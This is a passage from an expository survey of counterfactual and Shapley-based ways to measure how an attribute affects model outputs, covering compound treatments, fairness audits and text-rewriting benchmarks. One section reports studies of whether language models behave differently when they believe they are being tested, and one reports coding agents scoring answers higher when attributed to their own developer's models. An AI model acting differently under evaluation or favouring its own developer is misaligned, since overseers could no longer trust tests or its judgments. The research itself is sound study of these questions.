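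Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, argue for conditional averaging over marginal averaging. If x1 and x2 always agree, a model that returns x1 and a model that returns x2 behave identically on every input that occurs, but marginal averaging explains them differently. A developer could use this to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further so that it stopped depending directly on sex. The second network made the same prediction as the first in 98.5% of cases, but its marginal Shapley value for sex was zero. The conditional values were similar for both networks.

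Whether the zero is a mistake depends on which question the auditor is asking.

The second network ignores the sex column, and the marginal value correctly reflects that. An auditor who wants to know whether the predictions still track sex through other features needs a different measure, and the conditional value is one candidate.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between marginal and conditional Shapley values depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation should be true to the bank's model. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and reset each applicant's features to the average, starting with those with the highest Shapley values. Predicted risk fell much faster under the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking gave credit to features the model barely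 used.

A biologist looking for genes that influence a drug's effect uses a model only to learn about the data. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model they trained tended to rely on only one gene from each correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it spread credit across each group.

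Conditional averages are also harder to compute because they require a model of how the features depend on one another, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes. The terminology can mislead, so it is safer to check the formula than the label. Many papers call marginal averaging "interventional" and conditional averaging "observational", but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), which still describes the choice as controversial, puts several researchers on the opposite side from where Chen and colleagues put them.

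Like marginal averaging, counterfactual pairs are true to the model, which is what we want when we ask whether a scoring model responds to politeness.

### Inputs that the model never met

The main objection to marginal averaging is that it can create unrealistic inputs. If one feature is a number and another is its square, overwriting the first produces a row that cannot exist. Molnar, König and colleagues (*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, 2020) warn that a model has to extrapolate on such rows, and that the average counts them as heavily as realistic ones. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives an example with images. If a classifier tends to label any picture with many random black pixels "dog", blacking out pixels to explain why it recognised a dog will partly measure that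 tendency.

Frye and colleagues show that marginal Shapley values can rank the wrong features highest. They generated points with 20 features that all had nearly the same value, except that in 1% of the points the first five features had the opposite sign. A detector identified these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should rank those five features highest. Marginal Shapley values failed to do so for a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional Shapley values failed far less often. The marginal method combines values from different points, and the combinations were often outliers themselves.

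Unrealistic inputs are sometimes the right ones to use. Molnar and colleagues say that extrapolation is a problem when studying a model's behaviour on realistic data, but can be the correct choice when studying its sensitivity outside that data. The objection to unrealistic inputs is also weaker when the analyst changes one attribute of a real input than when a Shapley calculation replaces half of the features at once. In the small example, rows where x1 and x2 disagree make up 10% of the data, so the model has been trained on such rows. If the two always agreed, we could still run the model on a row where they differ, but nothing in its training would have determined the result.

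*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) proposes a compromise that sets the known features and averages over the others marginally, but discards any resulting input outside a region of realistic inputs. In the small case, all four combinations of x1 and x2 occur, so nothing is discarded and x2 gets no credit. If x1 and x2 always agreed, however, only the matching rows would remain, and x2 would get 0.25, as with conditional averaging. The compromise works as long as the features are not too closely linked.

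### Removing words from a text

For text, the features are usually *tokens*, the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks that a language model processes. A simple way to measure a token's importance is to delete it, or replace it with a blank, and see how the output changes. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can mislead. A classifier gives the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive, and replacing the second comma with a blank padding token lowers this to 0.890. The drop may be a reaction to the blank rather than evidence that the comma is important, because the classifier was not trained on sentences with a blank in the middle.

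Their remedy is to replace the token with words that could plausibly stand there:

1. Hide the token and ask a masked language model, which is trained to fill in gaps, how likely each possible token is in that position.
2. Put each likely candidate into the sentence and run the classifier.
3. Average the classifier's probabilities, weighting each by how likely the candidate is.
4. Compare this average with the probability for the original sentence.

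In symbols, the average is

```
p(positive | rest) = Σ p(positive | t, rest) · p(t | rest)
```

where t runs over the candidate tokens. Kim and colleagues make the comparison in log odds to base 2. On this scale, the blank costs the example sentence 2.5 points, while putting "a" in place of the comma costs only 0.13. "Not" would bring the probability down to 0.457, but the language model considers it unlikely, so it counts for little. Ignoring very unlikely candidates cuts the work from 30,522 tokens per position to an average of 791, with almost identical results.

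On film reviews, neutral words, which should score low, averaged 0.053 with this method and 0.175 with blanks. In another test, Kim and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring tokens and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. Their method did slightly better, but the replacements came from the same kind of language model that the method uses, which may have favoured it. The scores also depend on the method's language model. After that model was trained further on film reviews, the score of "film" in one example fell from 0.256 to 0.007.

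The weights p(t | rest) depend on the surrounding words, so this is conditional averaging. A word that the context makes almost certain therefore gets a score near zero, however much the classifier relies on it. The same weakness appears in the small case, where the model uses only x1. For an input with x1 = x2 = 1, averaging out x1 given x2 = 1 lowers the output only from 1 to 0.9, whereas marginal averaging would lower it to 0.5.

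### Why tone is not a set of tokens

Token scores are useful for questions about words. Two of the classifiers that Kim and colleagues studied misread a review that called a film "a glorious failure", and the scores pointed to the word "failure". Token scores are less useful for tone, which is spread over the whole text.

Suppose a scoring model adds 2 points to any answer with at least one polite word, and an answer contains "please", "kindly" and "thanks". Replacing any one of them leaves the score unchanged, so each appears to have no effect. Rewriting the whole answer rudely lowers the score by 2 points. Hiding all three words at once may not reveal this effect, because the rest of the answer is polite and the language model that fills in the hidden words will tend to choose other polite ones. The language model also becomes less reliable as more tokens are hidden, which is why Kim and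 colleagues stopped their replacement test at 20% of the tokens.

Shapley values handle this example better because they account for what happens when several courtesies are missing, and they give each of the three two-thirds of a point. But adding up token scores does not in general give the effect of tone, because many tokens also carry content. "Unfortunately" softens a refusal and also signals that it is one. Some of the tone is also not in any token. "Send me the file" is brusque because of what it lacks, and replacing its words one for one cannot turn it into "Could you send me the file, please?"

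Pixels have the same drawback. A patient's age shows throughout a chest X-ray, and blacking out patches does not produce an image of the same patient at another age. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, argue that larger features that people can interpret are more useful than pixels for working out how to change a model's behaviour. They add that such features bring back confounding. An analyst can set one pixel or column without changing the others, but changing the tone of a text requires a version in which only the tone differs.

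## Can everything else be held fixed?

An attribute reaches the model as words, so every edit changes the attribute together with the wording that expresses it. To make an answer polite, someone has to add "please", soften an instruction or open with thanks. A patient's gender appears as "female", a pronoun or a first name. Yang and colleagues conclude that every counterfactual edit to a prompt is a *compound treatment*, a term they take from epidemiology, where the same difficulty arose in studying obesity.

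### One treatment, many versions

Many studies have estimated how much obesity raises mortality. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, object that these studies never specify how people's weight would change. Dieting, exercise and surgery could bring someone to the same weight but affect life span differently, so "the effect of obesity" has no single value. Epidemiologists call a change whose method is unspecified an *ill-defined intervention*. Some researchers go further and treat a variable as suitable for causal study only if interventions on it are well defined, a rule set out in *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice*.

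VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, put the problem into symbols. Their main example is surgery, where the versions are the surgeons who might operate. If k is the version, we can write a scoring model as f(A, k, B), where k is now the wording that makes an answer polite or impolite. The condition that they call *treatment variation irrelevance* is then

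```
f(1, k, B) = f(1, k′, B)   for any two polite wordings k and k′
```

and the same for any two impolite wordings. If it holds, each answer has one effect of politeness. It can hold for one outcome and fail for another, so a choice of wording that makes no difference to a score for accuracy may still matter to a score for helpfulness.

Suppose we make curt answers polite in three ways. Adding "please" raises a model's score by 2 points, turning commands into suggestions raises it by 1, and opening with a compliment lowers it by half a point. Treatment variation irrelevance fails here, and Yang and colleagues list three remedies from the causal literature:

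- Narrow the treatment until its remaining versions make no difference. With surgery, one could treat an operation by each surgeon as a separate treatment, though VanderWeele and Hernán note that this is not always possible or desirable. With politeness, we can report the effect of adding "please".
- Try many wordings and show that the effect is stable. In this example it isn't, since even the sign changes.
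- Average over the wordings with stated weights. Equal weights give 0.83 points. If 80% of polite answers in practice say "please" and the other two wordings account for 10% each, the average is 1.65.

The average is often what people need. A patient who can't choose the surgeon wants to know how surgery turns out on average, and no health service could send every patient to its best surgeon. But VanderWeele and Hernán warn that when "treatment is better than control" is based on this average, it holds only for the current way of assigning versions. Their *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011) discusses the difficulty of using such an estimate to make decisions elsewhere. In our example, the 1.65 would be a poor forecast for a company whose staff open every answer with a compliment.

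Versions can also be assigned in more than one sensible way. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss a study of how much heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. One hypothetical programme moves everybody below the threshold to exactly 30 minutes. Another gives each of them a duration drawn at random from those of similar people who already exercise enough. Similarly, a rewriter making a text polite could make the smallest edit that counts as polite, as in the first programme, or imitate how people usually write politely, as in the second.

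Yang and colleagues use a form of averaging and compare its result with the effect of harmless rewording (discussed in a later section). They concede that their tests measure an average over the particular wordings they used, rather than the effect of the attribute itself.

### Should the consequences of an attribute change with it?

Suppose a model scores job applicants from a table that lists their gender and years of experience. It gives 4 points per year and adds 3 points for men. In the data, women have two years less experience than men of the same age and education, because they take more career breaks. Experience is then a *mediator*, a property through which part of the attribute's effect passes. If we change a woman with six years of experience into a man, should we keep the six years or raise them to eight?

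```
direct effect = f(man, 6 years) − f(woman, 6 years) = 27 − 24 = 3
total effect  = f(man, 8 years) − f(woman, 6 years) = 35 − 24 = 11
```

We measure the *direct effect* by holding the mediator at its original value. This shows whether the model treats two applicants with the same record differently because of their gender. The *total effect* lets the mediator change, so it also includes the effect of gender on the applicant's career before they applied.

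If the developer removes the bonus for men, the direct effect becomes zero but the total effect is still 8. An auditor who only swaps the gender column would find no effect, although the model still passes on a disadvantage from elsewhere. This may be justified, since an employer may have good reasons to value experience.

Overwriting a column gives the direct effect, as Loftus and colleagues proved for partial dependence. To get the total effect, we also have to know how much experience this woman would have had as a man. We can't learn this by testing the model, because it is a question about society. An auditor who assumes a gap of one year instead of two would get a total effect of 7 from the same model.

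Dahal, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *TabChange*, argue that flipping only the attribute, as most fairness tests do, can produce unnatural records. Their tool first measures how much information the attribute carries about the other columns. If it carries little, the tool flips the attribute and leaves the rest alone. If it carries a lot, a neural network encodes the record without the attribute and rebuilds it with the new value, adjusting the related columns. For example, an executive whose gender changes should end up with an occupation that reflects similar education and ambition. In 8 of 11 tests that changed one attribute, the tool produced records that were both natural and close to the original more often than two other generators did.

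Natural records are not necessarily the right ones for an audit, though. The tool relies on association, so it doesn't separate the consequences of gender from things that merely accompany it. If most of the women in a dataset happened to come from one city, the network might change the applicant's city along with their gender, and the result would be neither a direct nor a total effect. The tool also switches method at a threshold, so an audit of several attributes could report direct effects for some and something closer to total effects for others.

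Attributes of form have mediators too. Courtesy takes words, so polite answers tend to be longer, and if a model rewards length, part of the effect of politeness passes through length. Here we can't simply freeze everything. A rewriter who has to add courtesies without adding words must cut something else, perhaps some of the content. Either the length or the rest of the text has to give way, and the experimenter has to choose. (A typing error that the rewriter corrects along the way is different. Politeness doesn't cause good spelling, so the correction is an off-target change, and instructions to the rewriter can try to prevent it.)

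### Attributes that may have no separable core

The hiring example treats gender as a cause of career breaks and as separate from them. Several authors doubt that social categories can be separated from their supposed effects in this way.

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow's *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016) describes race as a composite of elements such as skin colour, dialect, neighbourhood, religion and social status. Researchers can vary some of these elements and study their effects, but changing one does not change a person's race as a whole. This view resembles the idea of a compound treatment, and Sen and Wasow see it as a way to make research on race feasible.

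Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a more basic objection. Causal models of fairness assume *modularity*, which means that altering one causal path leaves the others unchanged. Applied to sex, this presupposes a trait, "sex-on-its-own", that a person simply has and that then causes social facts such as their occupation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call this a conceptual error because they think many of these supposed effects are part of what makes sex the social category it is.

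If they are right, holding the career breaks fixed does not isolate gender in the hiring example, because it leaves part of gender unchanged. Letting the breaks change doesn't give a total effect either, because they would be part of gender rather than an effect of it. The conference version of their paper, *What's sex got to do with machine learning?*, suggests diagrams that show which features make up a social group's meaning. The counterfactual question would then be how that meaning would change if those features were different.

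In *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Andrew Smart argue that social categories may often be impossible to manipulate in the way a counterfactual requires. If so, the question "Would the model have accepted this applicant if she had been a man?" may have no definite answer, however carefully we edit the application.

Judea Pearl defends the opposite position in *Does Obesity Shorten Life? Or is it the Soda?* (2018). He rejects the slogan "no causation without manipulation" and holds that a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it. Sex is a cause by this definition because hormone levels and height depend on it. This answers the objection that nobody can assign a person's sex in an experiment. It is a weaker reply to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who dispute whether a person's occupation is a separate variable that responds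 to sex.

Experimenters can avoid much of this dispute by claiming only to measure the effect of a signal of race or gender, such as a first name or the word "female". These signals are specific strings of letters, so swapping one for another has a well-defined effect on a model's output whatever race and gender turn out to be. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment similarly measured the effect of names on employers.

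In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked the coding agents Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, to score a file of answers. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models. The agents all gave higher scores to answers attributed to more capable models. Claude Code also scored answers higher when they were attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 than when they were attributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets.

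The names clearly affected the scores. Betley and colleagues interpret the second result as agents favouring their own developer's models, but this is less clear, because a name also suggests how good an answer is likely to be. However, if both agents rated the same model as more capable, both should favour it. The reversal therefore supports the interpretation, at least on the dataset where it occurred.

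Experimenters who measure signals concede a good deal to the critics, because they claim to have found only the effect of one signal of race or gender, not the effect of race or gender itself. A model that ignores first names might still respond to dialect or to the name of a women's college. If penalising career breaks is itself a form of discrimination against women, a name swap cannot detect it, because both versions contain the same career breaks.

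### Do image classifiers rely on texture or on shape?

Different versions of a change can lead to opposite conclusions even when no social category is involved. One example concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which long dominated image recognition. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, investigated whether these networks recognise objects by shape or surface texture.

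Geirhos and colleagues first tried removing the texture, leaving only silhouettes or outlines, and the networks did much worse than people. But the networks had been trained on photographs, not drawings like these, so the unfamiliar style might have caused the drop. The researchers therefore used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images whose shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Then they counted how often people and networks classified the images by shape and how often by texture.

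Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. Those of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, matched the texture 77.9% of the time, and for three other networks this figure ranged from 57% to 83%. Training ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in the style of random paintings raised its share of shape answers from 22% to 81%, so the bias toward texture depends on the training data.

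Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one cue at a time instead. They smoothed away fine surface detail to suppress texture and converted images to greyscale to remove colour. To suppress shape, they cut each image into a grid of square patches and shuffled them. A 3×3 grid breaks up the object's overall outline, and a 6×6 grid also breaks up its parts. The table shows how much of their original accuracy the networks and people kept.

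| Suppressed cue | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 79.5% | 86.7% | 97.9% |
| Overall shape | 83.2% | 94.3% | 96.5% |
| Local shape | 27.6% | 61.8% | 76.3% |
| Colour | 92.4% | 94.8% | 99.9% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mostly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

The two results are compatible because conflict images show which cue the classifier follows when cues disagree, while suppression shows how much its accuracy depends on a cue when the others are still present. For example, a classifier that uses texture when it is available and shape otherwise would classify every conflict image by texture, yet lose no accuracy when texture is removed.

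The studies also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count many bottles side by side as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues count the contours of an object's parts as local shape, and suggest that reliance on these contours may explain the earlier result.

Neither set of edits isolates a single cue. Burgert and colleagues point out that the textures in the conflict images contain pieces of contour and cover the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage. People answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have biased them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues' own edits differ in strength. By their measurements, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffling left only 18% of the shape. So the difference between 79.5% and 27.6% is partly due to shuffling being the stronger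 edit. Shuffling also adds block edges that photographs don't have.

The measured preference for texture also depends on how answers are counted. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran many CNNs on the conflict images. When the networks could answer with any category they knew, they named the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time. When they had to choose from a preselected set of categories, the figures were 20% and 30%. Texture's share of the matching answers is 84% by the first count and 60% by the second. Both counts favour texture, but the first also shows that the networks usually recognised neither cue.

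### Does a model behave differently when it is being tested?

A safety test is less informative if a model behaves better in tests than in ordinary use. To check for this, researchers would like to change only whether the model takes its situation to be a test. They can't set this directly, so they either tell the model in a note whether it is being tested or make the prompt look more or less like a test.

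Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, added notes to 199 harmful requests in six languages and gave the requests to four models. The table shows how much more often the models refused with a note than without one.

| Content of the note | Rise in refusals, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| This is a formal AI safety evaluation, scored by a red-team review | 13.8 |
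| The same information, written as a configuration tag | 9.0 |
| An AI safety team reviews the logged responses | 7.1 |
| Responses are logged to improve the service | 2.5 |

The top two notes contain the same information, so the 4.8-point difference between them comes from wording and format alone. All of the notes raised refusals, so the direction of the effect is fairly stable, but its size varies.

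In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), 35 models complied with 18.0% of harmful requests that had no note, 13.2% when a note said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when a note said that the situation was real. The two notes make opposite claims but had nearly the same effect, so perhaps any reminder that the answer matters makes these models more cautious. Comparing the grader note only with no note would suggest that the models behave better under test. Comparing the two notes directly shows a difference of only one point, with slightly more compliance when the models were told about the grader.

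Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, instead rewrote 371 role-playing prompts that were obviously artificial. A language model wrote seven versions of each that sounded more natural, and they used a probe, a simple classifier applied to another model's internal activity, to pick the version that looked most like ordinary use. Averaged over six models, deceptive answers fell by 25.5 percentage points, while honest ones rose by 12.6 and refusals by 12.8.

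Refusals went up when Garg and colleagues told models they were being tested, and also when Xiong and colleagues made prompts look *less* like tests. The two studies used different models and prompts, but it is still hard to attribute both results to one belief.

An example from Xiong and colleagues suggests that the rewriting also changed the task. In the original prompt, the model plays an employee who wants to spread rumours about a rival called Emily and must reply to a colleague. In the rewritten version, a user who is competing with Emily asks how to reinforce the colleague's doubts about her. This turns a request for a line of fiction into a request for help with harming someone. A model could reasonably refuse only the rewritten prompt, whether or not it takes either one for a test. Xiong and colleagues checked all the rewrites by hand for changes of intent, but that did not keep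 the task the same. The rewriting also did not fully achieve its aim, since the probe still classed 73.6% of the new prompts as test-like.

A note in the prompt can also fail to fix what a model says about its situation, because the answer still depends on the rest of the prompt. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models told they were in real use still answered yes 15% to 55% of the time when asked whether they were being evaluated, depending on the model and the text. Text in the style of an AI researcher raised the share by 13 to 27 percentage points compared with ordinary writing.

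One solution is to vary the attribute separately from the feature that usually accompanies it. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) combines each of two purposes, testing a model and helping a user, with each of two formats, the rigid layout of a benchmark and casual conversation. Some of its prompts are ordinary requests rewritten as benchmark questions. Nayan and colleagues used these prompts to measure how well models tell tests from real use, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One version of Google's Gemma 2 scored 0.68 on ordinary chat transcripts but only 0.51 on these prompts. It recognised tests in benchmark format but also mistook nearly all the ordinary requests in that format for tests, so it had mostly been detecting the format.

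### What a report has to state

A reader told only that "politeness raises the score by 0.83 points" cannot repeat the test or apply the figure. The report should also state what the experimenter compared, for example polite answers with curt ones rather than with insulting ones. It should give the wordings and their weights, here three kinds of courtesy weighted equally. It should also state what else was allowed to change, perhaps the length of the answer but not its advice or typing errors.

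The same details would prevent misreadings of the other examples. Readers could not mistake "Changing the gender column from woman to man, with experience unchanged, adds 3 points" for the total effect of gender. "A note about a grader lowers compliance by 4.8 points compared with no note" is consistent with the finding that a note saying the opposite lowers it by 5.8 points.

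## How are changed inputs made, and how accurate are the effects they give?

An experimenter usually has only one version of each input. They can get the changed version by swapping words, using an image generator or a language model, asking a human editor, or searching existing texts. These methods can give quite different effects for the same model, so researchers have built datasets to test them.

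Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, call an attribute's average effect over a whole dataset its *causal concept effect*:

```
CaCE = E[f(X) | do(A = a′)] − E[f(X) | do(A = a)]
```

X is an input, and "do" marks an intervention. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, use a version for a single input x:

```
ICaCE(x) = E[f(X) | do(A = a′), U = u] − f(x)
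```

Here u stands for the circumstances that produced x, such as who wrote it and what happened to them, which stay the same. If x′ is the changed version of x, the estimate of ICaCE is f(x′) − f(x), and the average of these differences estimates CaCE. A classifier returns a probability for each class, so the effect is a list with one number per class.

The notation doesn't specify whether mediators may change. Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can change while all the others stay the same. A later benchmark, LIBERTy, allows the change to affect other concepts, so it measures total effects.

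### Word swaps and templates

Some edits are exact, such as recolouring a bar in a simple picture. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell whether the single red or green bar in a picture was horizontal or vertical. In one version of the data, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. The network's average output differed by 0.21 between red and green bars, but recolouring each bar had no effect.

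The closest equivalent for text is a word swap, such as "he" for "she". Everything outside the swapped words stays identical, and anyone can repeat the edit. But it works only for attributes that a few known words express. Even swapping gender is error-prone, because "her" becomes "his" in "her coat" but "him" in "I saw her", and a missed pronoun makes the patient's sex inconsistent within the note. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) add in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* that keyword replacement covers a limited range of cases and is hard to carry over to other languages.

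A template is a text with a gap, which the experimenter fills with each value of the attribute in turn. This avoids the grammatical problems, but the average describes the model's behaviour on those templates, which may be much simpler than the texts the model handles in use.

### Images changed by degrees

Most attributes of a photograph are harder to edit than the colour of a bar, so researchers use image generators. Goyal and colleagues trained one that compresses a picture into a short code and rebuilds it from the code and a chosen attribute value. They either drew codes at random and generated both versions of each picture, or encoded a real picture and generated only the version with the attribute changed.

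When 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical ones were red, the true effect of colour was 0.58. Generating both versions gave an estimate of 0.59, but generating only the counterpart of a real picture gave 0.30, about half the true effect.

Newer generators can change one property in small steps. Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, use editing models that follow instructions such as a request to darken a dog's fur. While producing the picture, the editing model makes one prediction that takes the instruction into account and one that ignores it, and combines them:

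```
guided = without + s · (with − without)
```

Raising s, the guidance scale, makes the picture follow the instruction more closely. Penzel and Denzler run the classifier on the whole series of pictures, estimate how steeply its output changes at each step, and average the absolute values of these slopes.

This can reveal effects that a single pair would miss. Their example is an age classifier and a young person whose brown hair turns grey and then white. Suppose the probability of "old" rises from 0.2 to 0.7 for grey hair and returns to 0.2 for white, because some young people bleach their hair. Comparing only brown with white gives an effect of zero, but the average absolute change per step is 0.5.

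Absolute values cannot cancel, so random fluctuations in the output also add to the score. Penzel and Denzler therefore shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and check whether the score for the real order stands out from the shuffled scores. They tested three cat-and-dog classifiers, two of them trained on data in which fur colour was correlated with the animal. When they lightened the fur of dark-furred cats, the average score was 0.0015 for the unbiased classifier and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones. Darkening the background never changed a classifier's answer, but its effect passed the shuffle test for all three, so even a small effect can pass.

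A generator may also change more than the experimenter asked for. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) gives beards as an example of how real attributes are often causally entangled. If the edit turns a bearded man into a woman, the beard should probably go too, but then the pair differs in more than one attribute. An advantage of images is that the experimenter can look through the series and discard bad edits.

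### Human edits and the first benchmark

Human editors can change an attribute that no list of words captures. For CEBaB, Abraham and colleagues started from 2,299 restaurant reviews and asked crowdworkers to change what a review said about the food, service, ambience or noise, and nothing else. In a toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes a review with terrible lobster and the same decor and waiter. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. Five other people labelled each aspect of every text, and in 99% of the edits the majority label matched the change the worker was asked to make. However, workers often had to rewrite much of the review.

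Readers also rated each text from one to five stars, so the data show how an edit affects people as well as models. Changing the food from bad to good raised readers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average and raised the ratings predicted by BERT, a small language model, by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, so BERT overestimated the effect of service.

Abraham and colleagues used these effects to test explanation methods that had not seen the edited reviews. Most did worse than a very simple baseline, and only two matched or beat it on any measure. To estimate the effect of better service on a review, the baseline picks another real review with good service and the same labels for food, ambience and noise, and compares the model's outputs for the two.

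### Rewriting by a language model, or finding a similar text

The baseline is a simple form of *matching*, which uses an existing text in place of a new one:

```
match(x) = the text with attribute value a′ that is most similar to x
```

The estimated effect is f(match(x)) − f(x). A match is a real text, so it is natural, but it was written about something else and may differ from x in many ways.

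The alternative is to have a language model rewrite x. Gat and colleagues put the attribute, its new value and a list of confounders to hold fixed into the prompt. For a direct effect, they add the mediators to that list. A rewrite stays much closer to the original than a match does, but nothing guarantees that the model follows the instructions. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls an ideal textual counterfactual intractable and treats rewrites as approximations. (The next section covers a way to cancel some of their side effects by rewriting twice.)

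Gat and colleagues compared the two approaches on CEBaB, using the human edits as the reference. They measured the *error distance* between the estimated and reference effects, which are both lists of numbers. This is the average of the straight-line distance between the lists, the difference in their direction and the difference in their overall size. For example, if an edit changes the probabilities of three classes by +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 and the estimate is +0.2, 0 and −0.2, the error distance is about 0.10.

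| Method | Average error on CEBaB |
|---|---|
| Rewriting, small model trained on human edits | 0.28 |
| Rewriting, ChatGPT with three examples | 0.30 |
| Rewriting, ChatGPT without examples | 0.32 |
| Matching, encoder trained on counterfactuals | 0.52 |
| Matching on the labels of the other aspects | 0.58 |
| Matching, encoder trained to predict the star rating | 0.66 |
| A random text with the new attribute value | 0.66 |

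(An encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, and the matching method compares these lists.)

Rewriting was clearly more accurate than matching. The best matching method's error fell from 0.52 to 0.09 when Gat and colleagues added the human-written counterfactuals to the texts it could choose from, so its main limitation was the lack of close matches in the collection. Averaging over ten matches or ten rewrites improved every method. Averaging over too many matches brings in poor ones, and for one classifier the error was lowest at around 20. Matching is up to 1,000 times faster than rewriting, however, which matters for large audits.

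They also proposed a weaker requirement than a small error. An explanation method is *order-faithful* if it ranks one change above another exactly when the first has the larger effect. They proved that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful if the approximations give the right output on average, while methods that use only correlations can fail. Whether rewrites meet this condition is an empirical question.

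### Regenerating the text from a causal model

CEBaB has an obvious weakness as a test, because a human edit is itself only a guess at how the review would have read. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, instead built a process that writes the texts, so that they could rerun it with one thing changed:

1. Draw a value for each concept, such as age or education, from a causal graph with explicit formulas and random noise.
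2. Draw a *persona*, a few background facts about the writer, and a *template*, an outline that the text has to follow.
3. Have GPT-4o write the text from the concept values, persona and template, always choosing the most likely next token so that no randomness enters at this stage.
4. Set one concept to a new value, keep all the noise from step 1, and recompute the concepts that depend on it.
5. Have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template.

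One of their examples is an interview with a male nurse on a psychiatric ward. The formula for a nurse's department is

```
department = round(0.5·gender + 0.4·race + 0.4 + noise)
```

Gender is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and race is 0 for this nurse. Department 1 is intensive care and department 2 is psychiatry. If the noise is 0.8, the man's value is 1.7, which rounds to 2, psychiatry. Changing his gender to female and keeping the same noise gives 1.2, which rounds to 1, intensive care, so the new interview is with a female intensive care nurse.

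The three datasets contain texts averaging 310 to 350 words. The first contains interviews with nurses, and the model predicts whether each nurse will experience no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work. The second contains imitations of medical forum posts, which the model classifies as describing migraine, sinusitis or influenza. The third contains applicants' personal statements, which the model sorts into three levels of quality.

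Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen 2.5 on the generated texts, and used Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. The eight explanation methods were rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro, five kinds of matching, and two methods that work on a model's internal representations, LEACE and ConceptSHAP. LEACE erases a concept from the representations. ConceptSHAP ranks concepts by importance for a whole dataset and cannot explain single predictions, so it is not in the table.

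To measure order-faithfulness, Toker and colleagues take two possible changes to each text, such as a different race and a different education, and compare how much each raises the probability of a given class. The score is the share of these comparisons in which the explanation puts the two changes in the same order as the regenerated texts do.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
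| Matching, encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching, predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general-purpose sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without label training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the concept (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

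This reverses the ranking on CEBaB. Every kind of matching beat rewriting, which put two changes in the right order only about half the time, which is chance level. So these rewrites did not satisfy the assumption behind the proof of order-faithfulness. Even the best method got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong.

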